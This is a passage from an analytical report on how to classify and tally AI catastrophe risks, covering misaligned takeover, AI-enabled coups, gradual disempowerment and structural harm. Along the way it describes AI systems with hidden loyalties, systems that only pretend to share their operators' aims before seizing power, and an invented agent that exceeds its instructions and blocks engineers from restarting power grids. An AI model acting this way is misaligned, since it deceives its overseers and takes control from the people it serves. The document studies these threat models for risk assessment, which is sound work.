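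Carlsmith's example of Bob and Fred suggests that such a system is aligned with its master. Under Google DeepMind's scheme, the answer depends on whose intent counts as the developer's. If it is the company's, the case is both misalignment, because the system knowingly acts against that intent, and misuse, because the company head uses it against that intent. If it is the company head's, the case is neither. Classifying by main cause is simpler. A person planned the betrayal and got what he wanted, so the case is misuse, and the outcome is a power grab.

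The remedies are harder to separate. To find a hidden loyalty, auditors have to search a model for a concealed objective, much as they would if the objective had arisen by accident in training. The online post on *AI-enabled coups* lists such audits, monitoring and better security among the measures that would help against both coups and AI takeover. So the argument that misalignment needs its own remedies is strong when misalignment is compared with a terrorist using an obedient system, but much weaker when it is compared with a hidden loyalty.

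Another hard case is a would-be dictator who loses control of his own AI. In the comments on Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger proposed separating catastrophes that an AI system's developers intended from those they did not. He counts someone who tries to become a dictator but fails to align the system among the accidents, because what the person wanted doesn't matter if he is completely unable to achieve it, and events would unfold and end much as in any other accident. In this report's terms, the case is a misaligned takeover.

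The rule works well for adding up an estimate. In the earlier example, Bruno counted twice the future in which an AI system overthrows the plotters it helped. Under the rule, that future is counted only as a takeover.

Bensinger's rule is less helpful for deciding what to prevent. The dictator's aims may not affect the result, but his attempt may give the AI systems their chance to seize power. One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempts such a coup probably makes it very easy for misaligned systems to take over. The plotter has to trust them with the coup and can't easily get people to supervise them, because most people oppose his plans. Stopping the plot would then also stop the AI takeover, yet an estimate based on the rule would attribute none of that risk to human ambition.

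Timing can also change the classification. Forethought describes plotters who unknowingly rely on systems that only pretend to share their aims. The coup might succeed for a while, until the systems seize power for themselves. This case would count toward an estimate of the number of AI-enabled coups, but not toward an estimate of permanent human dictatorship.

An even harder case to classify is a ruler who believes he is in charge, while AI systems that are almost certain to win in the end keep him on because he is useful in dealing with other countries. The participant who raised this example regarded it as a question of definition. By Bensinger's reasoning, it would count as an accident because the ruler cannot get what he wants in the long run, though people living under him might have no way to tell whether he or the AI systems were in control.

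### Whether every future war would count

Critics of the wider scope can object that it has no clear limit. Martin, for example, includes wars "caused or worsened by AI technologies". Armies will probably use AI for intelligence, planning and targeting in nearly every major war, so almost any of them could qualify, much as one could blame every war since the 1850s on railways. In one of his scenarios, the United States and China fight over Taiwan after an arms race, with new bioweapons and AI-driven drones, but they might have fought without AI. If all such wars count, the estimate of AI risk will include most of the risk of war.

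A counterfactual test can limit the estimate to catastrophes that would not have happened without AI. The test should apply to the catastrophe, not just to the war that led to it. If the war over Taiwan would have broken out anyway, but wiped out humanity only because of weapons designed with AI, the extinction still counts. If ordinary nuclear weapons would have done the same damage, the estimate should exclude the war, even though both navies used AI for targeting.

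A forecaster cannot run this test on a war that has not happened, but can compare the probability of war with and without AI. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of an existential war this century is 3% without AI and 5% with it. AI then adds 2 percentage points, but someone who counted every war fought with AI might report the full 5%. The 2 points could be a net figure. AI might add 3 points of risk and remove 1 by preventing some wars, for instance by making treaties easier to verify. Whoever publishes the estimate should say whether it is the net change or only the added risk.

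The test is easier to apply to lone attackers, because many of them now lack the ability to carry out an attack. If AI doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, about half of the successful attacks would have happened without it, or about a third if AI triples the chance. The share due to AI would be larger if AI also encouraged people who would otherwise never have tried. A coup carried out entirely by machines passes the test easily, since nobody could have staged one before.

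The result still depends on what "without AI" means. It could mean a world that never developed AI, or one in which AI progress stopped in 2026. Anyone deciding whether to allow more powerful systems needs a comparison with the second.

A catastrophe can also pass the test without being misuse. Forethought expects AI to raise the risk of ordinary coups by causing turmoil, for example through job losses. Governments that raise most of their revenue by taxing AI companies may also have less reason to keep their citizens prosperous. Suppose a colonel uses the turmoil to seize power with human troops and no AI. Without AI he might never have had the opportunity, so a broad estimate of AI risk could include his coup if it proved permanent. But the coup would belong under structural risk, because he did not use AI to carry it out.

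## The case for counting gradual disempowerment and other structural harm

The catastrophes considered so far mostly involve an actor that seeks power or tries to do harm, such as a misaligned system, a terrorist or a general. People could also lose control of their societies without any such actor, by gradually replacing themselves with AI because each step is useful. Those who count this outcome argue that it could be as permanent as a coup. Critics reply that it would either require misaligned systems or leave some people in charge, so an estimate that covers AI takeovers and human dictatorship already includes most of this risk.

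### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think it matters more that these institutions can't run without human work and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

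In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Shops sell coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to more complex ones. If AI could do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, workers would have few other jobs to move to. They would lose their wages and most of their influence as customers. A firm that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to one that didn't. People would also have less reason to train for work that machines would soon take over, which would speed up the replacement.

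Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has encouraged them to build schools and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to have a similar effect. The comparison with oil gives some support to this view but doesn't prove it. Norway remained a democracy after growing rich on oil, though it was already a democracy before then and still needs people to staff its ministries and army.

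Cultures also depend on people. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them, which limited how harmful a culture could become. AI systems that write, recommend and eventually consume most culture could keep such a belief alive without human followers. A small early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could make another company's model behave similarly.

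Using one institution to repair another can shift the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens who used to fund the state will depend on it for their living. The state then gains power over them just as it stops needing their taxes. If voters ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, they give it more power over what they read. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco firms did for decades.

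Human disempowerment could be mild or severe, and neither form requires an AI system to seek power. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks towards nothing. They compare this to the Indigenous cultures of North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities.

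The argument rests mostly on history and on reasoning about incentives. Gradual disempowerment scenarios add social institutions to older, more technical accounts, but *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises them for saying too little about those institutions. Some researchers have begun to look for early signs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines chatbot use for cases in which users lose touch with reality or with their own values, or act against those values. If teams of people and AI systems had this problem but still outperformed people working alone, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people care about. Signs of the problem in chatbot conversations would not by themselves show that such teams will outperform people working alone.

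### Getting what one can measure

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a similar slow failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). He begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime, or by discouraging people from reporting it. An AI system that tries a huge number of strategies for lowering the reported number may well settle on one that doesn't prevent crime.

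For a while people could notice such failures and choose better measures. Eventually, in Christiano's account, society would become too complex for them to do this without more AI systems, which would also pursue something measurable. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies while their advisers manipulated them into thinking they had some effect on the world. Because people really would get richer for a time, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". The other half of his essay describes something closer to an ordinary AI takeover, in which systems seek influence for themselves until human control suddenly fails.

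Christiano presents both halves as what happens if people fail to align AI systems with their operators' intentions. Whittlestone and a co-author list the slow half among risks with structural causes, separate from accidents and misuse. In their reading, competent people with no bad intentions hand over control because they can't otherwise keep up with their competitors. Both descriptions fit the story, so anyone who classifies it by its main cause has to decide whether the systems' flawed goals or the competition mattered more. In the version by Kulveit and colleagues, there may be no flawed goals, because society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system does the task its users set.

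### Slow damage and sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) instead classifies risks by how the catastrophe unfolds. A risk is decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, typically one caused by a superintelligent system. It is accumulative if many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh's example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have ruined public debate, and governments watch everyone. None of these changes ends civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, markets crash, and countries that no longer trust each other go to war.

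Accumulative risk is broader than structural risk because it also includes misuse, such as people using AI to launch cyberattacks. It also differs from gradual disempowerment. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society breaks down, but in the milder scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues, public services may work better than ever while citizens lose their say over them.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years.

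### Whether obedient systems would prevent it

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, published a detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues in August 2025. In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he argues that the convincing versions of their scenario either need misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power.

Davidson writes that if machines did all the work, wages would disappear and the income would go to the machines' owners, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to humans. People with money would also still decide which culture sold. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the dominant countries. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose control and would have strong reasons to prevent it.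 Davidson accepts that everyone could lose power even if alignment were solved, but he guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

In the online discussion of *Gradual disempowerment*, one reader raised similar doubts, asking how shareholders would ever lose their purchasing power and why no politician would win by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues of AI gods. One of the paper's authors replied that people could become seriously disempowered without any of the reader's assumptions failing completely, and expected the assumption about AI rights to weaken first. If the law let AI systems own property, income could begin to bypass people altogether. Davidson sees no competitive pressure towards such a law, though he allows that people might grant AI systems rights out of sympathy.

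The argument from competition works better for control over decisions than for control through ownership. Imagine two companies with equally obedient AI systems. The first lets its systems make every decision, while the second has managers approve each one, which takes days instead of seconds. The first company will probably win, so competition makes the managers unnecessary. But its owners can still keep the profits and the right to replace the systems. Davidson makes a similar point about his own money, which his AI systems could invest without supervision while he continued to own it.

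Ownership doesn't always protect people, however. Kulveit and colleagues borrow an example from another writer: the English landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The entrepreneurs were also people, so for humanity as a whole to lose power this way, AI systems would have to own the wealth themselves or direct it in ways that its legal owners could no longer understand or change.

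The argument from truthful advisers assumes, perhaps wrongly, that an obedient system would tell people what they need to hear and that they would act on it. Steven Byrnes pointed out in the discussion of the paper that people have conflicting wishes. Someone may want a good future but also want to avoid causing trouble or questioning a cherished belief. An AI system that respects those immediate wishes is still doing what its user wants, even if the user ends up miserable or dead. So a bad outcome doesn't prove that the system was misaligned. Byrnes was undecided between this reasoning and the more hopeful view that people who hear bad news will ask what they can do about it.

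Davidson tried to build the strongest case against his own position. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them and governments prefer AI that justifies their policies. Companies therefore stop offering truthful systems, although they know how to make them, and eventually deceive themselves too. The few people who still want the truth control less than 1% of the world's wealth. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, because AI systems will have to be truthful wherever people can check their answers, and that truthfulness may carry over to other subjects. He also thought companies' own employees would have strong reasons to want honest systems.

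Much of the dispute depends on what counts as an aligned system. If it must bring about what people would want after careful thought, any future they would regret on reflection is evidence of misalignment. If it only has to pursue the aims its developers and users intend, an assistant that flatters customers because they and its developers want flattery is aligned, and the harm is structural. The second meaning fits this report's definition of misalignment, so a structural catastrophe with obedient systems is at least possible. Davidson's objections make it look less likely than the other routes.

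He also argues that a slow danger gives people time to understand it and respond, possibly with the help of powerful AI, so much of the work can wait. This is persuasive if people keep the means to respond. Kulveit and colleagues fear that votes, strikes and protests will have lost much of their force by the time the problem is obvious. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that the process would be gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and might take just a few years. He calls it a "Phase 2" problem, which people would face even after solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse. They would still have reasons to hand over power voluntarily.

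Davidson's preferred outcome is hard to place in an estimate. In it, a few owners and officials keep their power while everyone else loses theirs legally, without a coup or an AI takeover. This counts as gradual disempowerment if the term covers most people losing their influence, but not if it requires all of humanity to lose it. One participant in the online discussion gave a probability of about 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power and loss of democracy taken together, 20% to AI systems scheming against their developers, and about 10% to a direct takeover once people had taken precautions. Someone who agreed with Davidson could accept the 40% and still think it very unlikely that all of humanity would lose control.

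### Giving up control and living well

Kulveit and colleagues consider the mild version of their scenario a grave loss. They write that even if the quality of life never fell below its present level, humanity could no longer direct resources towards the ends it chose. They compare people in a more extreme version to cattle on an industrial farm, which get food and shelter from a system they neither understand nor influence.

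Davidson questions whether handing decisions to AI has to be bad. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could be better in all three respects. Handing over decisions might even give people more effective control over their lives, because more of what they wanted would happen. On this view, refusing to hand over control to well-aligned systems could be a grave mistake.

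*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that disempowerment can mean several things, and that the most problematic kind may never happen. Carlsmith's 95% estimate for the step from disempowerment to existential catastrophe was about misaligned systems that had taken power in ways nobody intended. It is little evidence about what would happen if people gave up control willingly and were glad they had.

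It matters whether people who hand control to AI systems could later take it back. A patient who lets a surgeon make the decisions can usually find another surgeon. If people could dismiss their AI systems just as easily, they would have delegated control without losing it, and this would not be a catastrophe by Sienicki and Sienicki's test. If they could never take control back, their consent would also bind children not yet born. Someone who values self-government for its own sake might call that a catastrophe even if the children lived comfortably, while someone who cares only about how well people live might not. Bostrom's definition does not settle the matter, because it refers to humanity's potential for "desirable" development and people disagree about what is desirable.

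The effect on an estimate can be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that Grace and Henry both see a 30% chance that by 2100 people will have willingly and permanently handed nearly all decisions to AI and will live well, and a 5% chance that they will have done so and will live badly. Grace counts both futures as catastrophes and reports 35%, while Henry counts only the second and reports 5%. Isabel shares their forecasts but thinks there is an even chance that permanently losing control is a catastrophe even if people are content with it. She might report 20%, which is the 5 points for the second future plus half of the 30 for the first.

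If Grace and Henry stopped using the word "catastrophe", as Chalmers suggests, they would find that they expect the same things to happen but disagree about whether one of them is good. Their dispute is therefore more than verbal, but evidence about how AI will develop is unlikely to resolve it.

An estimate limited to extinction avoids this question, though it can still include gradual causes. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that humanity had an additional 50% chance of gradually ceding the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction. He expected industries to automate until they could sustain an economy without humans, and that economy to then kill people through pollution, exhausted resources, war or all three. Henry and Grace would both count that future.

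### Systemic harm without an existential catastrophe

Some people who doubt that misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe still take structural harm seriously. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control of them.

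They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By this they mean that nobody knows whether the true risk is above zero, and that research might settle this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observations are unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

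Narayanan and Kapoor then list large-scale harms that they place below the catastrophic level:

- entrenched bias and discrimination
- massive job losses in specific occupations, worse working conditions and growing inequality
- concentration of power
- loss of social trust, a polluted information ecosystem and a declining free press
- democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule

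They don't rank these harms against one another. They judge the harms as a group to be less severe than an existential catastrophe but, if AI is a normal technology, far more important to address, because they come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests, which amplifies problems that society already has. They cite the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality.

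They note that their shift of focus roughly matches Kasirzadeh's move from decisive to accumulative risk, except that Kasirzadeh's account depends largely on attackers, while they worry about the current path of capitalism and think the harms on their list are unlikely to be existential. They give no probabilities, but their estimate of existential catastrophe would presumably be low and would leave out almost everything that concerns them. Their analysis also excludes military AI, so it doesn't address scenarios in which robots replace an army.

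Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Kulveit and colleagues about whether societies will stop needing people. They expect that automated tasks will become cheap and that people will move to other tasks and spend a growing share of their work controlling AI. Their evidence for slow adoption includes a study of Americans in August 2024, which found that 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old, and even recent ones would not show whether human work will eventually lose its value. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control for decades but say they don't know what will come after that. People could therefore still lose their influence later, in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear.

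## The case against sorting catastrophes by a single cause

The arguments so far about which kinds of catastrophe to count work only if each catastrophe fits under a single heading. Some of the examples did not fit well, such as the dictator who loses control of his own AI. Some researchers think most AI catastrophes would, like this one, have several causes, and that naming just one would mislead people about who was responsible and what could have prevented the disaster.

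### Krueger's objection to "accident"

In January 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger argued that the usual choice between accident and misuse is harmful. He expects companies to release AI systems recklessly because most of the damage from a disaster would fall on other people. He considers this the default for any technology with large effects on outsiders, unless regulation prevents it. Calling a resulting disaster an accident makes it sound unpredictable and excuses people who should have known the danger, including some who almost certainly did know. Calling it misuse suggests that somebody intended the harm, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Krueger writes that most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit.

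Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He includes cases where people lose control of AI systems. Even in the scenarios described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, developers race each other and teams talk themselves into cutting corners. So Krueger could call a catastrophe structural while Carlsmith counted it as misaligned power-seeking, even if both expected the same events. Someone who knew only that Krueger considers most of the risk structural might wrongly conclude that he doesn't worry about misaligned systems.

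After readers objected, he added that he was mainly criticizing the presentation of the two words as the only alternatives. He is persuasive on this narrower point, because a company that knew the danger and released its system anyway does not obviously fit either word.

### Whether the dispute is about a word

In the comments, Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety paper, had nearly the opposite reaction to the word "accident". When a product fails, he wrote, calling it an accident leads people to ask why nobody dealt with the problem. People call the Boeing 737 MAX disasters accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah thought "structural" was more forgiving, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point but still worried that "accident" leads people to think developers only need to be more careful,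 when their incentives push them towards less caution.

Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "accident" implies that nobody is to blame. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Another reader replied that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word. A third proposed "recklessness" instead. Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless would assume the warning was about someone else, and that "recklessness" draws attention to the developers' state of mind and away from the AI system. He also disliked "accident", because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

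Byrnes wanted to keep a distinction between cases where the people who turned on an AI system wanted it to kill everyone, as newcomers tend to assume, and cases where it does so although they didn't want that. Krueger answered that a known side effect is not an accident. This is a fair objection to the word "accident", but the distinction is still useful because people can foresee a side effect without wanting it. A newcomer who misses this will look for someone who intended the harm and overlook how hard the system is to control.

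Byrnes then asked how much of the argument was about connotations. He asked whether Krueger would still object to an essay if software replaced every "accident" in it with a longer phrase, meaning an incident that the people who started the AI program did not specifically intend and desire. This test resembles the one Chalmers recommends for verbal disputes. Krueger said he would still object, partly because even the longer phrase assumes that there is one such program, an assumption he thinks excludes many possible catastrophes.

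Changing the terms therefore leaves part of the disagreement unresolved. Byrnes described a case that fits neither "accident" nor "misuse". Two countries at war both use AGI, and the generals on each side accept that it will kill enemies and bystanders. Between them, the two systems kill everybody. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers intended this, and that an intention is perhaps best understood as an incomplete specification. Both agreed that accident and misuse are not a good pair of categories for AI catastrophes, but Byrnes regards the unclear cases as marginal. He argues that a power-seeking AI system that kills everyone clearly does something its makers didn't want. Better terminology can't settle how often the unclear cases would arise, because that depends on how catastrophes happen.

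### Malice, incompetence and incentives together

Krueger made a similar complaint in a comment on Whittlestone and Sam Clarke's post about structural risk. The post said one could describe the fatal Uber crash as an accident, though one with structural causes. Krueger found it hard to imagine that the engineers didn't realise the car would be less safe without its emergency brake. He thought they chose to look good anyway, and perhaps told themselves that it made little difference or that they had no choice because their livelihoods depended on it.

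Clarke largely agreed in a reply collected in *All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*. Clarke wrote that things can go wrong because of malice, incompetence or incentives, and that the reason is often "a complicated mixture of all three". A case could still be called misuse when the cause is mostly malice, an accident when it is mostly incompetence, and structural risk when it is mostly incentives. But Clarke found it unclear what "mostly" means and thought sorting cases this way was rather unnecessary.

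Krueger suggested using the law's degrees of fault. People may intend a harm, know that it will follow as a side effect, know that there is a chance of it, fail to see a chance they should have seen, or have no way of expecting it. Only the last counts as an accident, and a reckless company clearly fits one of the others. But the scheme grades people rather than catastrophes, and people who contribute to the same catastrophe may deserve different grades. It also reveals little about the AI system. Two companies could be equally negligent, though one released a system that seeks power and the other a system that follows a terrorist's instructions.

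### One disaster under four published schemes

An invented example shows how much a catastrophe's classification depends on the scheme. An AI company, afraid that a rival will overtake it, cuts its safety tests short and releases a powerful AI agent. A criminal orders the agent to black out one city until the city pays a ransom. The agent shuts down the power grids of several countries and blocks the engineers who try to restart them. The criminal, who only wanted money, can't stop it either, and millions of people die.

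The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides AI harms into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides them into malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) describes a database that held 1,725 risks from 74 documents by March 2026, and classifies them both by cause and by the kind of hazard or harm. Google DeepMind divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks.

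| Scheme | Deciding rule | Where the blackout goes |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Misuse if "actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm"; malfunction if systems "fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways" | Misuse and malfunction |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse if a user does deliberate harm "against the intent of the developer"; misalignment if the system "knowingly causes harm" against that intent | Misuse, together with either misalignment or a mistake |
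| Hendrycks and colleagues | Causes may be "intentional, environmental/structural, accidental, and internal" | All four categories |
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | "Each risk is classified under exactly one level within each category" | Responsible entity: "other"; intent: unclear; timing: after deployment |
| Slattery and colleagues, by hazard or harm | "some risks span multiple domains" | Cyberattacks, competitive dynamics, and AI pursuing its own goals or lacking robustness |

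*The scenario is invented. The last column applies each published rule to it.*

Hendrycks and colleagues give the race between the companies its own category, while Bengio and colleagues discuss the pressure to put speed first as an obstacle to managing risks. They reserve "systemic" for risks that result from widespread deployment across society, such as lost jobs. Shah and colleagues would probably not count the blackout as structural, because they keep that category for harms that no human or AI intends and that a change in one person's behaviour would not have prevented. The criminal intended some harm, and without him nothing would have happened that day. But the agent was badly tested and available to anyone, so another criminal might soon have used it, and stopping this one might only have delayed the disaster. Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw this weakness in explanations that cover only the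 last step.

The agent's excess is hard to classify for a different reason. DeepMind's line between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the agent knew, and Shah and colleagues define "know" broadly enough to include cases where the agent can't state the reason for its behaviour, as long as the reason lies in the system or its training and the system could in principle predict it. The excess is misalignment if the agent kept the grids down because it had learned that longer blackouts bring larger ransoms, but the spread is a mistake if nobody had told the agent that the city's grid was connected to others. Someone who saw only the blackouts could not tell which it was. Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by counting both unreliable systems and loss of control as malfunctions, but this groups errors with behaviour closer to deliberate defiance.

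Only Slattery and colleagues require a single answer, and only when they classify by cause. They say that this simplifies reality, because many risks emerge from interactions between people and AI systems. They coded the responsible entity as "other" for about 21% of the risks they classified by cause, either because the risk arose from such an interaction or because its source was unclear. Intent is even harder to classify. MIT's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database's website, defines a risk as intentional if it comes from "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". The criminal expected the first blackout but not the rest. Read literally, the definition would also make a harm intentional if the company had foreseen it and released the agent anyway. This is close to Krueger's view of known side effects, but far from what most people mean by intending something.

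These differences matter less if the schemes are only meant to help people choose precautions. Shah and colleagues grouped risks by the remedies they need, since measures against bad human actors differ from measures against bad AI systems. For mixed cases they recommend combining the remedies for each part, but they leave open whether some combinations need remedies of their own. For the blackout, this would mean restricting who can use the agent, monitoring what they do with it and training it not to exceed its instructions. Putting the case under two headings helps the company remember all three measures.

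Treating the categories as shares of a total is riskier. Slattery and colleagues attributed 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. These are percentages of entries drawn from published lists, and the database doesn't record how likely or severe each risk is, so the figures don't show that AI systems would cause 42% of catastrophes. Slattery and colleagues also haven't formally tested whether independent users would classify new risks in the same way.

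Classifying the blackout by its main cause runs into Clarke's difficulty with "mostly". Proper testing might have revealed the agent's flaw. Without the criminal, nobody would have pointed the agent at a power grid. If the agent had stopped at one city, there would have been a serious crime but no catastrophe. The race, the crime and the flaw were all necessary, so asking what the catastrophe depended on doesn't identify a main cause. A tie-breaking rule can still assign a category. The blackout would count as unintended by the reasoning Bensinger applied to the failed dictator, because the criminal lost control of what he had started. That convention works for keeping a tally, but it doesn't show that the agent's flaw mattered more than the race or the crime.

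### Adding categories that overlap

The choice of convention can change an estimate a great deal. In an invented example, Jack estimates a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe: 3 points from misalignment alone, 2 from misuse alone, 1 from structural causes alone and 4 from mixed disasters like the blackout, which need all three. If he counts the mixed disasters under every heading they fit, he gets 7% for misalignment, 6% for misuse and 5% for structural risk. Each figure is correct, but they add up to 18% because the mixed disasters are counted three times. Subtracting the 8 extra points brings the total back to 10%.

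A reader who sees only the 7%, 6% and 5% can't work out the 10% total. The total could be anywhere from 7%, if every misuse or structural catastrophe also involved misalignment, to 18%, if the categories never overlapped.

Putting each mixed disaster under a single heading would correct Jack's total, as it did Bruno's, but his figure for misalignment would be 7% if the mixed disasters were counted as misalignment and 3% if they weren't. Two people with identical beliefs could therefore publish misalignment figures that differ by more than a factor of two. Comparing their totals would show that they agree, but comparing their misalignment figures would not, unless they also agreed on where mixed cases belong.

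The overlapping figures are more useful for deciding what to prevent. Because the mixed disasters need all three causes, perfect alignment would remove 7 points of Jack's risk, stopping all misuse would remove 6, and removing the bad incentives would remove 5. These figures add up to more than the whole risk because each includes the mixed disasters, which any one of the three measures would prevent. Whittlestone and Clarke similarly recommend asking how much improving incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures, rather than what share of the risk is structural.

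Clarke raised the problem of overlap again when a reader tried to infer the importance of different fields of work from a survey about AI catastrophe scenarios. Clarke answered that the scenarios overlapped and that certain kinds of cooperation would probably make both catastrophic misalignment and war less likely. The reader thought the overlap was fairly small, especially between the scenarios about AI systems gaining influence and those about war and misuse. If so, adding the probabilities overstates the total risk only slightly. For example, if mixed disasters accounted for half a percentage point of risk instead of 4, Jack's three figures would add up to 7.5%, against a true total of 6.5%. But knowing that the overlap is small requires an estimate of it.

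### When an earlier catastrophe prevents a later one

Other catastrophes exclude each other, as Hendrycks and colleagues note about some of those they describe. Their probabilities can be added, but each must account for the chance that another catastrophe happens first. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a small group uses AI to seize permanent control of the world, which would prevent an AI takeover. If there is no such coup, the chance of a later takeover is 25%. The takeover can happen only in the 80% of futures without a coup, so its probability is 25% of 80%, or 20%. The total risk is then 40%. Adding 25% to 20% would overstate it as 45%.

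Now suppose that new laws halve the risk of a coup to 10%. The probability of a takeover rises to 25% of the remaining 90%, or 22.5%, although AI systems are no more dangerous than before. Coup risk falls by 10 points, but the total falls by only 7.5 points, from 40% to 32.5%, because takeover risk rises by 2.5 points. Someone who followed only the takeover figure might think that alignment had become harder.

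This assumes that a coup makes a later takeover impossible. A coup may instead make one more likely if the plotters depend on AI systems they can't supervise. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 50% after a coup and 25% without one. With a 20% risk of a coup, the probability of a takeover is 10% + 20% = 30%. Halving the coup risk lowers it to 5% + 22.5% = 27.5%. Reducing the risk of a coup therefore lowers the risk of a takeover if coups make takeovers more likely, and raises it if they make takeovers less likely. The categories also overlap in this example, because some futures contain both a coup and a takeover.

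Slow catastrophes are especially sensitive to the order of events, because they take time and something else may end human control first. In the first example, a coup and a takeover each had a 20% chance. Suppose gradual disempowerment has a 50% chance if neither happens. Only 60% of futures get that far, so its overall probability is 30%. If the coup and the takeover each had a 40% chance, it would be only 10%. A low figure for gradual disempowerment, like Frank's low figure for dictatorship, may therefore come from someone who expects people to lose control earlier in another way.

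## How much of the gap between sceptics and the concerned depends on the category

Comparing estimates by category requires forecasts from people who answered questions about the same outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected two such sets from people who disagree about AI. In both sets, counting more outcomes reduced the ratio between the two sides' estimates but widened the gap in percentage points.

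### The 2022 tournament

The larger set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in particular dangers or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. They debated in teams and wrote down their reasons. Because nobody could check forecasts for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

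Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the median AI expert saw a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 2.13% chance. For extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The experts' estimate was therefore about eight times the superforecasters' for extinction and less than six times for the broader catastrophe, but the absolute gap was smaller for extinction, at 2.6 percentage points compared with almost 10.

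Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when nobody will soon prove them wrong. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk.

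### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned

Some readers of these results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments for AI risk, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study of AI alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

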